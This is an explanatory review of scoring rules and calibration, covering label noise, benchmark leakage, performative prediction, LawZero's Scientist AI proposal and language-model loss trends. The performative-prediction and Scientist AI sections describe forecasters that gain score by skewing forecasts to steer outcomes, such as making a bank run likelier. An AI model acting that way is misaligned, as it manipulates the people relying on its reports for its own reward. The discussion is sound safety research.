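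Later image models did not all follow this pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest and most accurate models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that larger datasets explain the change, because a model that cannot memorize its data has nearly the same loss on training examples and new ones. However, the 2021 study found that the amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration, so dataset size is probably not the whole explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) emphasizes when training stops. Engineers often train classifiers past the point where test loss starts to rise, because they judge them by accuracy, whereas language model developers stop before that point.

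Some newer models are underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six types of image model on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that three recent ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had a calibration error of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an error of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

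Recalibration can also make calibration worse when the new images differ from those used to fit it. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised EVA's calibration error by 3.4 percentage points. Corruption lowers a model's accuracy more than its confidence, which partly offsets underconfidence. If temperature scaling has already removed the underconfidence, corruption makes the model overconfident.

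### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping, a common defense against overfitting, keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss on held-out data. Berta and colleagues tracked the two parts of this loss, calibration error and refinement error, while training an image classifier. The two errors reached their minimums at different times, and the version with the lowest total loss had neither the best calibration nor the best separation of the classes.

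Since recalibration can remove much of the calibration error afterward, they propose ignoring that error when choosing which version of the model to keep. After each pass through the data, they fit a temperature on the held-out records and compute the loss with that temperature applied. They keep the version with the lowest such loss, even if another version had a lower loss before temperature scaling. On three image datasets, this generally gave a lower final loss than ordinary early stopping followed by temperature scaling. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 records, but results on smaller datasets were noisier.

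Dividing the log-odds by a single temperature T corrects some forecasts better than others. Berta and colleagues prove that it removes all calibration error from a linear model when the two classes are equally common and their inputs follow normal distributions that differ only in having opposite means. It cannot improve the logistic curve fitted to the two uniform distributions, because it only changes b, which training has already set to its best value. Correcting that curve requires a more flexible relabeling, such as isotonic regression, which fits any function that never decreases.

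Good calibration on the training data does not guarantee good calibration on new data. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) measured calibration throughout the training of small networks on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in ten classes. With an optimizer called Muon, the calibration error on the training images fell almost to zero while the networks remained severely overconfident on test images. To try to prevent this, they changed the training loss to take account of how far each image is from being misclassified, including after small changes to the image. This improved calibration on new images without reducing accuracy, and the networks trained with Muon benefited most.

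## When recorded outcomes do not represent what is being forecast

A strictly proper score rewards a model for predicting the labels in its data. In the rain examples, each label recorded the actual weather, so a model that learned the distribution of the labels had learned the chance of rain. In many other datasets, some labels are wrong, some outcomes go unrecorded, some forecasts change the event they describe, or some facts have no label at all. A model can then reach the best possible expected score and still give the wrong answer to the question its users care about.

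### Wrong labels

Suppose an observer records the wrong weather on a share e of days, chosen at random. If the true chance of rain is q, a day enters the records as wet with probability

(1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = e + (1 − 2e)q

This is the optimal report under every strictly proper score, because the score depends only on the records. If e is 0.02, a 40% chance of rain becomes 40.4%, which hardly matters. A 1% chance becomes 2.96%, almost three times the true probability, because two thirds of the days that the observer recorded as wet were dry.

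Someone who knows e can reverse the formula. If the model forecasts r, the true chance is

q = (r − e)/(1 − 2e)

This turns 0.0296 back into 0.01, but for rare events the result is sensitive to small errors in e. Using 0.025 for e gives 0.0048, and using 0.03 gives a negative probability. Checking 1,000 labels by hand estimates e with a standard error of about 0.004, nearly half the probability being estimated. The correction also requires the model to have learned the label frequencies rather than memorized individual labels.

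*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines tests in which language models forecast news events. The recorded outcomes in these tests are wrong often enough to matter. One automated system for looking up the answers got 1% to 5% of them wrong, and the betting site Polymarket has settled some questions incorrectly.

Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share e of the labels is wrong, this forecaster's average logarithmic loss is ½ + e. A second forecaster knows the same probabilities but never reports anything below t or above 1 − t. The average loss of this clamped forecaster is

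½ + e − t(1 + 2e) − ln(1 − t)

The best limit is t = 2e/(1 + 2e), which lowers the loss by 2e − ln(1 + 2e), or roughly 2e². With e = 0.02, the clamped forecaster never reports a probability below 3.8%, and its loss is 0.5192 instead of 0.5200. Clamping is crude because it replaces every probability below 3.8% with the same number. Reporting e + (1 − 2e)q for each event would lower the loss further, to 0.5186.

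Paleka and colleagues conclude that label noise stops scoring rules from being strictly proper. More precisely, the logarithmic score is still strictly proper for the recorded label, but an honest forecast of the event misstates the probability of that label.

### Information from after the forecast date

The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait. Researchers usually backtest instead. They choose a past date, try to restrict the model to information available then, and ask about events whose outcomes are now known. If later information leaks in, the best-scoring forecast is the probability given that information too, which may be close to 0 or 1 even if the right forecast on the chosen date was 0.5.

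Search engines with a date filter leak in this way. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from January to September 2024 and found one, dated January 14, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize for the Japanese organization Nihon Hidankyo, which the Nobel committee announced in October. The ranking of results can also leak later information, because a present-day algorithm ranks even the old pages. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

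A model's training data can also extend past the cutoff its developer states. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, had an official cutoff of October 2023, and its answers normally stayed within it. When researchers gave the cutoff as November in their prompt, the model gave the date of the November 15 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. This suggests that the training data included later material but doesn't prove it, because October newspapers had already discussed a November visit and the model could have guessed the day.

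A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated training cutoff, and researchers can restrict searches to archives with reliable dates or use older search methods. Discarding pages that mention later events is less safe. The original version of an updated page might have pointed to the wrong answer, so removing the page can make the forecaster look better than it was. People may also have published forecasts on betting-site questions for years, so a model that matches the human average may only have copied it.

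Leakage is harder to prevent when researchers train on past questions as well as test on them. A model that has learned who won an election can infer who won the primaries. Training on the questions in date order avoids this, but the model then practices only short-range forecasting, because it has already learned the outcomes up to shortly before each one it forecasts. Paleka and colleagues would like a method that penalizes memorizing events, but they do not have one.

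### Outcomes missing from the records

In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. By 2025 the answer was known, so the question could go into a test set. The answer had to be "no", because a "yes" could not have been known until she turned 100 in 2026. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can therefore answer correctly without knowing anything about her health.

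In general, suppose that events that happen enter the records with probability a, and events that don't happen enter with probability b. By Bayes' rule,

recorded odds = true odds × a/b

If an event has a 10% chance, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, its odds in the records rise from 1/9 to 1/3, so the model learns a probability of 25%. Someone who knows a and b can divide the model's odds by a/b to recover the 10%. If b is zero, every record is a "yes" whatever the true chance, so no correction is possible.

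This happens with questions that have distant deadlines. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether some event will happen within ten years, and each event has a 30% chance spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about 30 questions have resolved, all of them "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set needed no forecasting because they had resolved early, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. Their remedy is to keep only questions for which researchers could verify every possible answer by the test date. Another remedy is to score a forecast that can already be checked, such as the chance that the event happens within the first year. Each unresolved question then counts as a "no" for that year.

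Questions that researchers write afterward from news reports have a related bias, because newspapers mostly report what happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked this beforehand, and the detail reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on this dataset without news articles. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its accuracy was only 55%. Adding altered versions of the questions that have the opposite answer helps, but many of the resulting questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

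### Inputs unlike the training data

Accurate, complete records can still come from conditions that differ from those in which people will use the model. A forecast gets the best expected score under a strictly proper rule only if it is right for almost every input drawn from the training distribution. Suppose the training data contain no air pressures below 960 millibars. Two models can agree at every pressure in the data, and so have the same loss, while one gives a 10% chance of rain in a hurricane at 920 millibars and the other gives 90%. Only the form of each model, such as an assumption that the log-odds of rain change linearly with pressure, determines its forecast at 920 millibars.

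If the new inputs occurred in training, but less often, the training loss still limits the error. When no input is more than C times as common in deployment as in training, the average KL divergence in deployment is at most C times the training average. For example, if the training average is 0.002 nats and storms rise from 1% of days to 50%, C is 50 and the average in deployment could be as high as 0.1 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, that allows an average error of up to 0.22 in the probabilities.

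When some inputs are more common in use than in the training records, the usual remedy is to weight each record by the ratio of its input's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If storm days make up 100 of 10,000 training records but half of the days in use, each storm day gets a weight of 50 and each other day about 0.5. If the model class contains the true distribution, the weights make no difference with unlimited data, because the true probabilities give the best expected score at every input. Otherwise, the weights determine which inputs the model fits best. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because half of the total weight now falls on only 100 records. It cannot help with inputs that are missing from the training records. It also fails if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, as when a new dam alters the chance of a flood after a given amount of rain,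 and the model then needs outcomes recorded after the change.

The mix of questions also affects tests of forecasters. In ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions for language models, 3,220 of 6,402 questions come from one database of armed conflicts and follow two templates. A good average score on this set is weak evidence of skill on other subjects.

Changing the mix of questions can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on events with a 5% base rate and events with a 50% base rate. The first predicts the rare events perfectly but has the baseline Brier loss of 0.25 on the others. The second always predicts the base rate for the rare events but lowers the loss on the others to 0.15. With equal numbers of each kind, their average losses are 0.125 and 0.099, so the second does better. The first would do better if rare events made up more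 than about 68% of the questions.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts influence the outcomes they aim to predict. For example, forecasting a bank run might affect whether one happens. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and two colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for such forecasts in 2020, and distinguished performatively optimal models from performatively stable ones. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that result from its use, with those data held fixed for the comparison.

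Let f(p) be the chance of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. The forecast is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat fixed points as the standard of honesty, because only then does the report match what the forecaster expects after making it. In their example, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

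f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table gives the expected scores for these and three other forecasts.

| Published forecast of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | −0.081 | −∞ |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.090 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | −0.240 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | −0.090 | −0.325 |
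| 0.97 | 0.936 | −0.061 | **−0.252** |
| 1 | 0.946 | **−0.054** | −∞ |

The honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected score, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. The forecaster can expect a higher score by overstating the probability of a run. The best forecast is 1 under the Brier score and about 0.97 under the logarithmic score. Either forecast makes a run about 94% likely, and the forecaster gains because an almost certain outcome is easier to predict.

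The tangent formula shows why this happens. The expected score of the report p is G(p) + (f(p) − p)G′(p), and its slope is

(f(p) − p)G″(p) + f′(p)G′(p)

The first term is the ordinary incentive to match the probability, and the second comes from the forecaster's influence. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so a fixed point other than 0 or 1 can be the best report only if the second term is also zero. This requires that a small change in the forecast has no influence there or that G is flat there, as it is at 0.5 for the Brier and logarithmic scores.

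Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases in which even a unique fixed point is not optimal. Suppose f(p) = 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8), so that the event's probability changes by a fifth of any change in the forecast. The single fixed point is 0.8, but the best report under the Brier score is 0.9, which gives the event a probability of 0.82. They also show that if f is a random smooth function, then under mild conditions the best report is almost never a fixed point between 0 and 1. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best report under the Brier score and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model that includes audits.

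For a yes-or-no event, a different rule can make the error as small as one likes. Setting the slope to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p)

If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K. With K = 100 and an influence f′ of at most 1, the best report is within 0.01 of the resulting probability. But the weight G″ is then about 17 million times as large at 2/3 as at 1/2, so the forecaster has almost no reason to be careful near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has similarly uneven stakes. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows only a limit on the forecaster's influence.

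A more practical remedy is to hold the outcomes fixed while the model learns. A model trained on the outcomes that followed an earlier forecast cannot lower its loss by changing them, so it learns their frequency. Under suitable conditions, repeating this with each new forecast leads to a fixed point, where the forecast matches the frequency it produces. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.5 produces a run 47.6% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.476, and the forecasts eventually reach 0.1. A first forecast of 0.7 leads to 0.718 and eventually to 0.9. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

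Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome in such a way that no fixed point exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, officials impose social distancing and few cases follow. Otherwise they do nothing and many cases follow, so every forecast is wrong. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving one probability of many cases with distancing and another without it. If the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision, these two conditional probabilities don't depend on what the forecaster reports.

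Ordinary proper scores still do not guarantee honesty, because only the forecast for the chosen policy is scored. Suppose the true chance of an outbreak is 0.5 under policy A and 0.9 under policy B, and officials pick the policy with the lower forecast chance. An honest expert leads them to A and expects a Brier score of −0.25. An expert who falsely claims 0.95 for A leads them to B and expects −0.09, and nobody tests the false claim because A is never tried. One solution, from Boeken and colleagues, is to score an unbiased estimate of the divergence between the forecast and the resulting distribution, which removes the reward for predictable outcomes. For the Brier score, this requires at least two independent outcomes after the same forecast, which real decisions seldom provide.

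### Facts that no record contains

Suppose a data set contains thousands of press releases about new products, and 90% of them call the product safe. One possible explanation is that 90% of the products are safe and companies always tell the truth. Another is that only half are safe, and companies call all of the safe products and 80% of the unsafe ones safe. Both explanations imply a 90% chance that a press release calls its product safe, so they get the same score on every record under every scoring rule. But when a press release calls a product safe, the chance that it is safe is 100% under the first explanation and about 56% under the second.

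More press releases would not help, because data cannot change the prior odds between two accounts that always assign it the same probabilities. Inspecting some of the products would show which account is right, but nobody can directly inspect what a company's managers believed or intended. For such facts, a learner needs either indirect evidence to which the two accounts assign different probabilities or a prior that favors one of them.

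Human writing consists mostly of records like these, since it shows what people claimed much more often than whether they were right. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would learn from such records and still answer questions about the facts behind them. Yoshua Bengio leads the project, called Scientist AI, at the nonprofit LawZero. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes it as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

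The central component, the Predictor, would give a probability for any statement in ordinary language. Its training data would label measurements, computed results and proven theorems as facts. Nearly everything else would be labeled as a communication act, which records that a certain person or organization made a claim at a certain time. Whether the claim is true would be a hidden variable, which the system would have to include among its possible explanations of why someone made the claim.

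The target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, the result of updating a prior P₀ on n records, rather than the true distribution P*. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor "honest" if it is faithful to this posterior, and they accept that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. In the press release example, an honest Predictor would report a probability of safety between 56% and 100%, depending on the prior weights of the two accounts. The posterior also gives a definite probability for hidden facts, such as whether the managers meant to deceive, even if no record shows them.

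### LawZero's requirements

Training must minimize an objective J that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other set of answers. The posterior is then the only minimizer, just as the true distribution is the only minimizer of expected loss under a strictly proper scoring rule. The problem is too large for anyone to compute the posterior exactly, so training has to approach it indirectly. Bengio and colleagues leave the quality of the approximation to future work.

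The class of models must also be realizable, meaning that it contains at least one correct causal model of the world. Bengio and colleagues consider this plausible because their class includes anything expressible in language, mathematics or computer code, much like the programs in Solomonoff's mixture. The data must also be informative, meaning that as records accumulate, they reveal as much about the causal model as all the facts observable in principle would. Hidden intentions would still be unobservable, so the Predictor may have to remain uncertain about them forever.

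Changes over time require the separate assumption that every future event follows a causal mechanism that already operated in the past. The Predictor may be unsure which mechanism that is, but the causal laws do not change.

Finally, no part of training, including the objective, the rule for updating the model, and the choice of which version to keep, may reward or penalize the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who, wanting to predict the World Cup accurately, forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The newspaper's forecaster has the same incentive to make a bank run more likely.

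The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, such as the chance of a run if the system publishes 0.9. Separate code, the Scaffold, would use these forecasts to look for an answer that stays correct once published. If there are several, it would choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit. For example, a rule that prefers the lowest risk of harm would choose 0.1 in the bank example. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which calls its own approach complementary, points out that the problem of multiple answers then arises in the Scaffold instead of the Predictor.

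### What the argument assumes, and what critics object to

The case for accuracy depends on an unproved assumption that, with enough training, the Predictor comes close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions people ask. The proof that confident errors become rare requires little more than this assumption. A confident error here means that the Predictor is nearly certain when the posterior is not, so the result does not cover cases where the posterior itself is confidently wrong. Errors may do the most harm on rare questions, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor may be overconfident on these, just as an established scientific theory can fail in conditions that nobody has tested.

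They also assume that the explanations with the most posterior weight usually involve facts about the world, not only facts about who said what. They reason that a single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain many people's statements in many contexts. This argument is reasonable when the sources observed the fact independently, but weaker when they copied one another or shared a motive to mislead, because a shared error or motive then explains their statements just as simply.

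A further assumption is that the model's statements mean what its users take them to mean. A hidden variable labeled "the product is safe" could instead track whether inspectors would approve the product, which would fit almost all the same records. This is part of the problem of ensuring that a model's answers reflect what it has learned internally, which Paul Christiano and two colleagues named "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Bengio and colleagues expect consistency across paraphrases, measurements and contradictory claims to determine what such statements mean. They also require the system to state the hidden facts its explanations rely on. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, since a model may have internal knowledge it cannot put into words.

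The paper's main safety theorem concerns dangerous Predictors, those whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit, even with a filter that withholds answers the Predictor itself judges risky. It states that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The proof is a few lines of algebra, but the safety claim depends on R and C both being small, which the paper argues informally. In one illustration, a chatbot can cause serious harm only if the Predictor makes 10,000 particular errors. If each error has a probability of 1% and they are independent, the probability that all of them occur is 10^(−20,000). The theorem does not assume independence, and one systematic bias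 could produce many of these errors together.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which discusses an earlier version of the proposal, argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that a successful version would run into the same alignment failures as systems that pursue goals. Another objection to the earlier version was that a predictor ignoring the effects of its own words describes a world in which it doesn't exist. The 2026 design partly addresses this by letting users ask what would happen after publication. Critics also doubt that Scientist AI could catch up with the leading AI systems in time to matter.

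Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their assumptions by comparing the probability the Predictor gives that a claim is true with the probability it gives that someone made the claim, and by checking that it gives paraphrases the same probability. Researchers could also search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

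## What language models show about training with proper scores

During pretraining, a language model learns from text much as a weather model learns from rain records. At each point in a document, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and training raises its logarithmic score on the token that actually follows. Developers then usually train the model further with rewards, many of which are not proper scores.

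### Scoring a whole text word by word

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model assigns the four words probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.02, each conditional on the words before it. The negative logarithms add up to 10.8 nats, an average of 2.7 nats per word. The exponential of this average, called the perplexity, is about 15, the same as for a model that gives 15 words equal probability at every step.

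The total also scores the sentence as a whole. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts is a product of next-word distributions:

p(x₁…xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The four probabilities multiply to 0.00002, whose logarithm is −10.8. Next-word training therefore applies the logarithmic score to a forecast over all possible texts, and only the distribution that generates the training texts gets the best expected score. As with the knockout tournament, nobody has to list the other possible texts.

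KL divergence adds up over the words of a text, so small errors per word accumulate. A divergence of 0.01 nats per word becomes 10 nats over 1,000 words, which makes a typical human text of that length about 22,000 times less probable under the model than under the true distribution. The training loss is also an average only over predictions that follow human-written text. When a model continues its own writing, an early mistake can lead to a passage unlike any in the training data, and a low training loss guarantees little about the model's predictions there.

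Other strictly proper scores can train a language model too. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, built a model that predicts one vector for every four tokens, and a second network turns the vector back into text with over 99.9% accuracy. The model can produce sample vectors but cannot compute their probability density, which rules out the logarithmic score. Shao and colleagues use the energy score instead:

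S(P, y) = E|X − X′| − 2E|X − y|

This score is twice the CRPS, with vectors in place of single numbers, and it requires only samples from the model. The paper compares its model with ordinary ones using the Brier score, which also needs only samples. To estimate it, the paper draws two samples, counts how many match the actual text, and subtracts one if they match each other. On average this gives 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ², the Brier score apart from a constant. By this measure, the paper's model performed about as well as strong ordinary models while using less computation.

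### What people write and what is true

Suppose 20% of the training sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". The best forecast gives Sydney a probability of 0.2, although the capital is Canberra. A model that gave Sydney zero probability would have infinite loss.

The right probability also depends on the earlier text. It might be 1% after the opening of an encyclopedia article and 90% after "Here are some common mistakes in geography". Training therefore rewards a model for predicting errors wherever people make them. As with the press releases about safe products, the score depends on the recorded words, so a model can predict them perfectly without anyone having labeled which claims are true.

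Developers also choose the training texts. Doubling the share of computer code changes the distribution the model learns, so "the true distribution of language" has no meaning until someone specifies a collection of texts.

### What a falling loss shows

The loss is the entropy of the text plus the model's KL divergence from the true distribution, and nobody knows the entropy. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* describes Claude Shannon's approach, which takes the limit of the uncertainty about a letter given the letters before it, as the number of earlier letters grows. A finite sample can only approximate that limit. In 1951 Shannon used people's guesses to estimate that printed English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of entropy per letter.

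Researchers now often extrapolate from the losses of many models. They fit a curve of the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant E is the loss that the curve predicts for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put it at 1.69 nats per token in 2022. Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same results, which they had read off a published chart, and got 1.82. Even an exact value for E would equal the entropy only if the largest models could represent the true distribution and training could find it.

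On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured before any reward training, on a fixed set of text from its own code. Yang (2026), reporting for the Chinese news site DoNews, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 at the level where models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist proposes such losses as a basis for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards.

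If the models predicted the same tokens from the same preceding text, the entropy cancels when their losses are subtracted, so the KL divergence fell by 0.99 − 0.76 = 0.23 nats per token. How much divergence remains depends on the entropy. If the entropy is 0.70, the divergence fell from 0.29 to 0.06, a drop of about four fifths, but if it is 0.40, the divergence fell from 0.59 to 0.36, with most of it remaining. According to Yang, Pachocki acknowledges that the entropy is unknown and adds that small reductions in loss near this lower limit could bring large gains in ability.

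In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Since entropy is never negative, a loss of 0.76 could fall at the faster rate for less than five years, and the true entropy probably sets a much earlier limit.

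Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI divided text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and that the published comparison of models may not correct for this. If tokens become 10% longer, a model that predicts the text equally well has a 10% higher loss per token, so the change would probably hide some progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions that OpenAI admitted its test set was small.

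A model's usefulness also depends on more than its loss. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite nearly three years of progress between them, and attributes most of that progress to later training. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

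### Calibration before and after reward training

The GPT-4 technical report (OpenAI, 2023) gives the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice exam questions and compared the probability it assigned to each answer letter with how often that letter was right. The expected calibration error was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after reinforcement learning. Each answer is a single token, so the pretraining loss directly scores the probabilities that the researchers checked.

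One reason for the change is that rewarding correct answers amounts to using the linear score, because the model's expected reward is the probability that it gives the right answer. Training on this reward pushes the model toward giving its most probable answer every time, so how often it gives an answer no longer shows how likely that answer is to be right.

Calibrated probabilities do not prevent false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing correct answers with recognizing them. They imagine a test in which half of the items are correct answers from the training distribution and half are wrong answers chosen at random. To use the model as a classifier, they count an answer as correct if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. They prove that

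error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − (number of right answers)/(number of wrong answers) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers above the threshold and their true total probability. It should be small after pretraining, because if the model's total were too high or too low, rescaling it would lower the cross entropy. This is the relabeling argument with a single adjustable number. A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier fails on 15% of the test items and δ is zero, the model writes a wrong date at least 29.7% of the time.

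Kalai and colleagues derive a rough minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The reasoning goes back to a method of Alan Turing's that Good published in 1953, which uses the share of items seen once to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. A model with no information about a birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability. That forecast is right given the model's information, but nearly every date the model generates from it will be false.

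Kalai and colleagues also blame the way researchers grade models. Most of the benchmarks they examined give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. They propose announcing a threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

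For longer answers, the probabilities of individual words are hard to interpret because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) had models answer the same question repeatedly and grouped the answers by meaning. They treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence, so if 70 out of 100 answers meant "Canberra", the confidence would be 70%. On trivia and mathematics questions, pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated by this measure, though nobody had trained them to be. Models trained with reinforcement learning were not well calibrated, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering.

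They explain this by linking calibration to easy improvements in the loss. If a model gives "Canberra" too often, making that answer slightly less common would lower its loss. The model can learn this correction easily only if it can predict its own answer frequencies before it starts writing. It usually can for a short direct answer. It often can't when the answer depends on a long calculation, so pretraining may leave the miscalibration in place.

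### Training on resolved events

Developers can also apply a proper score to a probability the model writes down, as they would with a human forecaster. They show the model a question about an event, with news from before a cutoff date. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a number such as 0.3. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns that number into a reward.

The model states its probability at the end of a text that it samples word by word, so training cannot simply follow the slope of the loss as it does with a weather model. It usually uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead. The model answers each question several times, and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four answers give an event probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their logarithmic scores average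 −0.81, so training favors the answers of 0.6 and 0.8. If the event does not happen, it favors 0.2 and 0.4. Over many similar questions, these adjustments cancel out when the stated probability matches how often the event happens.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B in this way on 5,120 automatically generated questions, with the logarithmic score as the reward. The training forecasts were dated up to January 30, 2025, and all the test forecasts were later. A separate language model with access to later news determined the outcomes, which avoids human labeling but introduces some label noise. The table compares the trained model with the original, with the median of seven answers from the original, and with a model about seven times as large. Lower is better in every column.

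| Model | Brier loss, 293 Metaculus questions | Calibration error | Brier loss, 500 generated questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one answer | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Original, median of seven | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Trained | **0.179** | **0.104** | **0.198** | **0.060** |
| Larger model, Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The improvement is large, partly because the original model was so poor. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier loss of 0.25 and an average logarithmic score of −0.693, which is better than the original model's −0.721 on the Metaculus questions. Always forecasting the overall frequency of events would also have beaten the original model's Brier loss, unless that frequency was between 45% and 55%. The comparison doesn't include such a forecast, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the base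 rate. Taking the median of the original model's forecasts barely helped, which suggests that its errors were mostly systematic rather than random variation between answers.

### Finding evidence and judging it

A forecaster can have a poor score because it misjudges the evidence or because it never found the right evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, separate the two for a model that searches a news archive before it answers. Let q be the probability of each outcome given everything published by the forecast date, h the probability given the articles the model retrieved, and p the forecast it reports. With d as the divergence of the scoring rule, the expected loss compared with a perfect use of the whole archive is

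average of d(h, q) + average of d(p, h)

Ye and colleagues call the terms the information gap and the reporting gap. In the rain example, someone who could have read the barometer but reports the long-run 30% has an information gap of 0.09 on the Brier score and no reporting gap. Someone who reads it and reports 99% on days with a 90% chance of rain has no information gap but a reporting gap of 0.0081 on those days.

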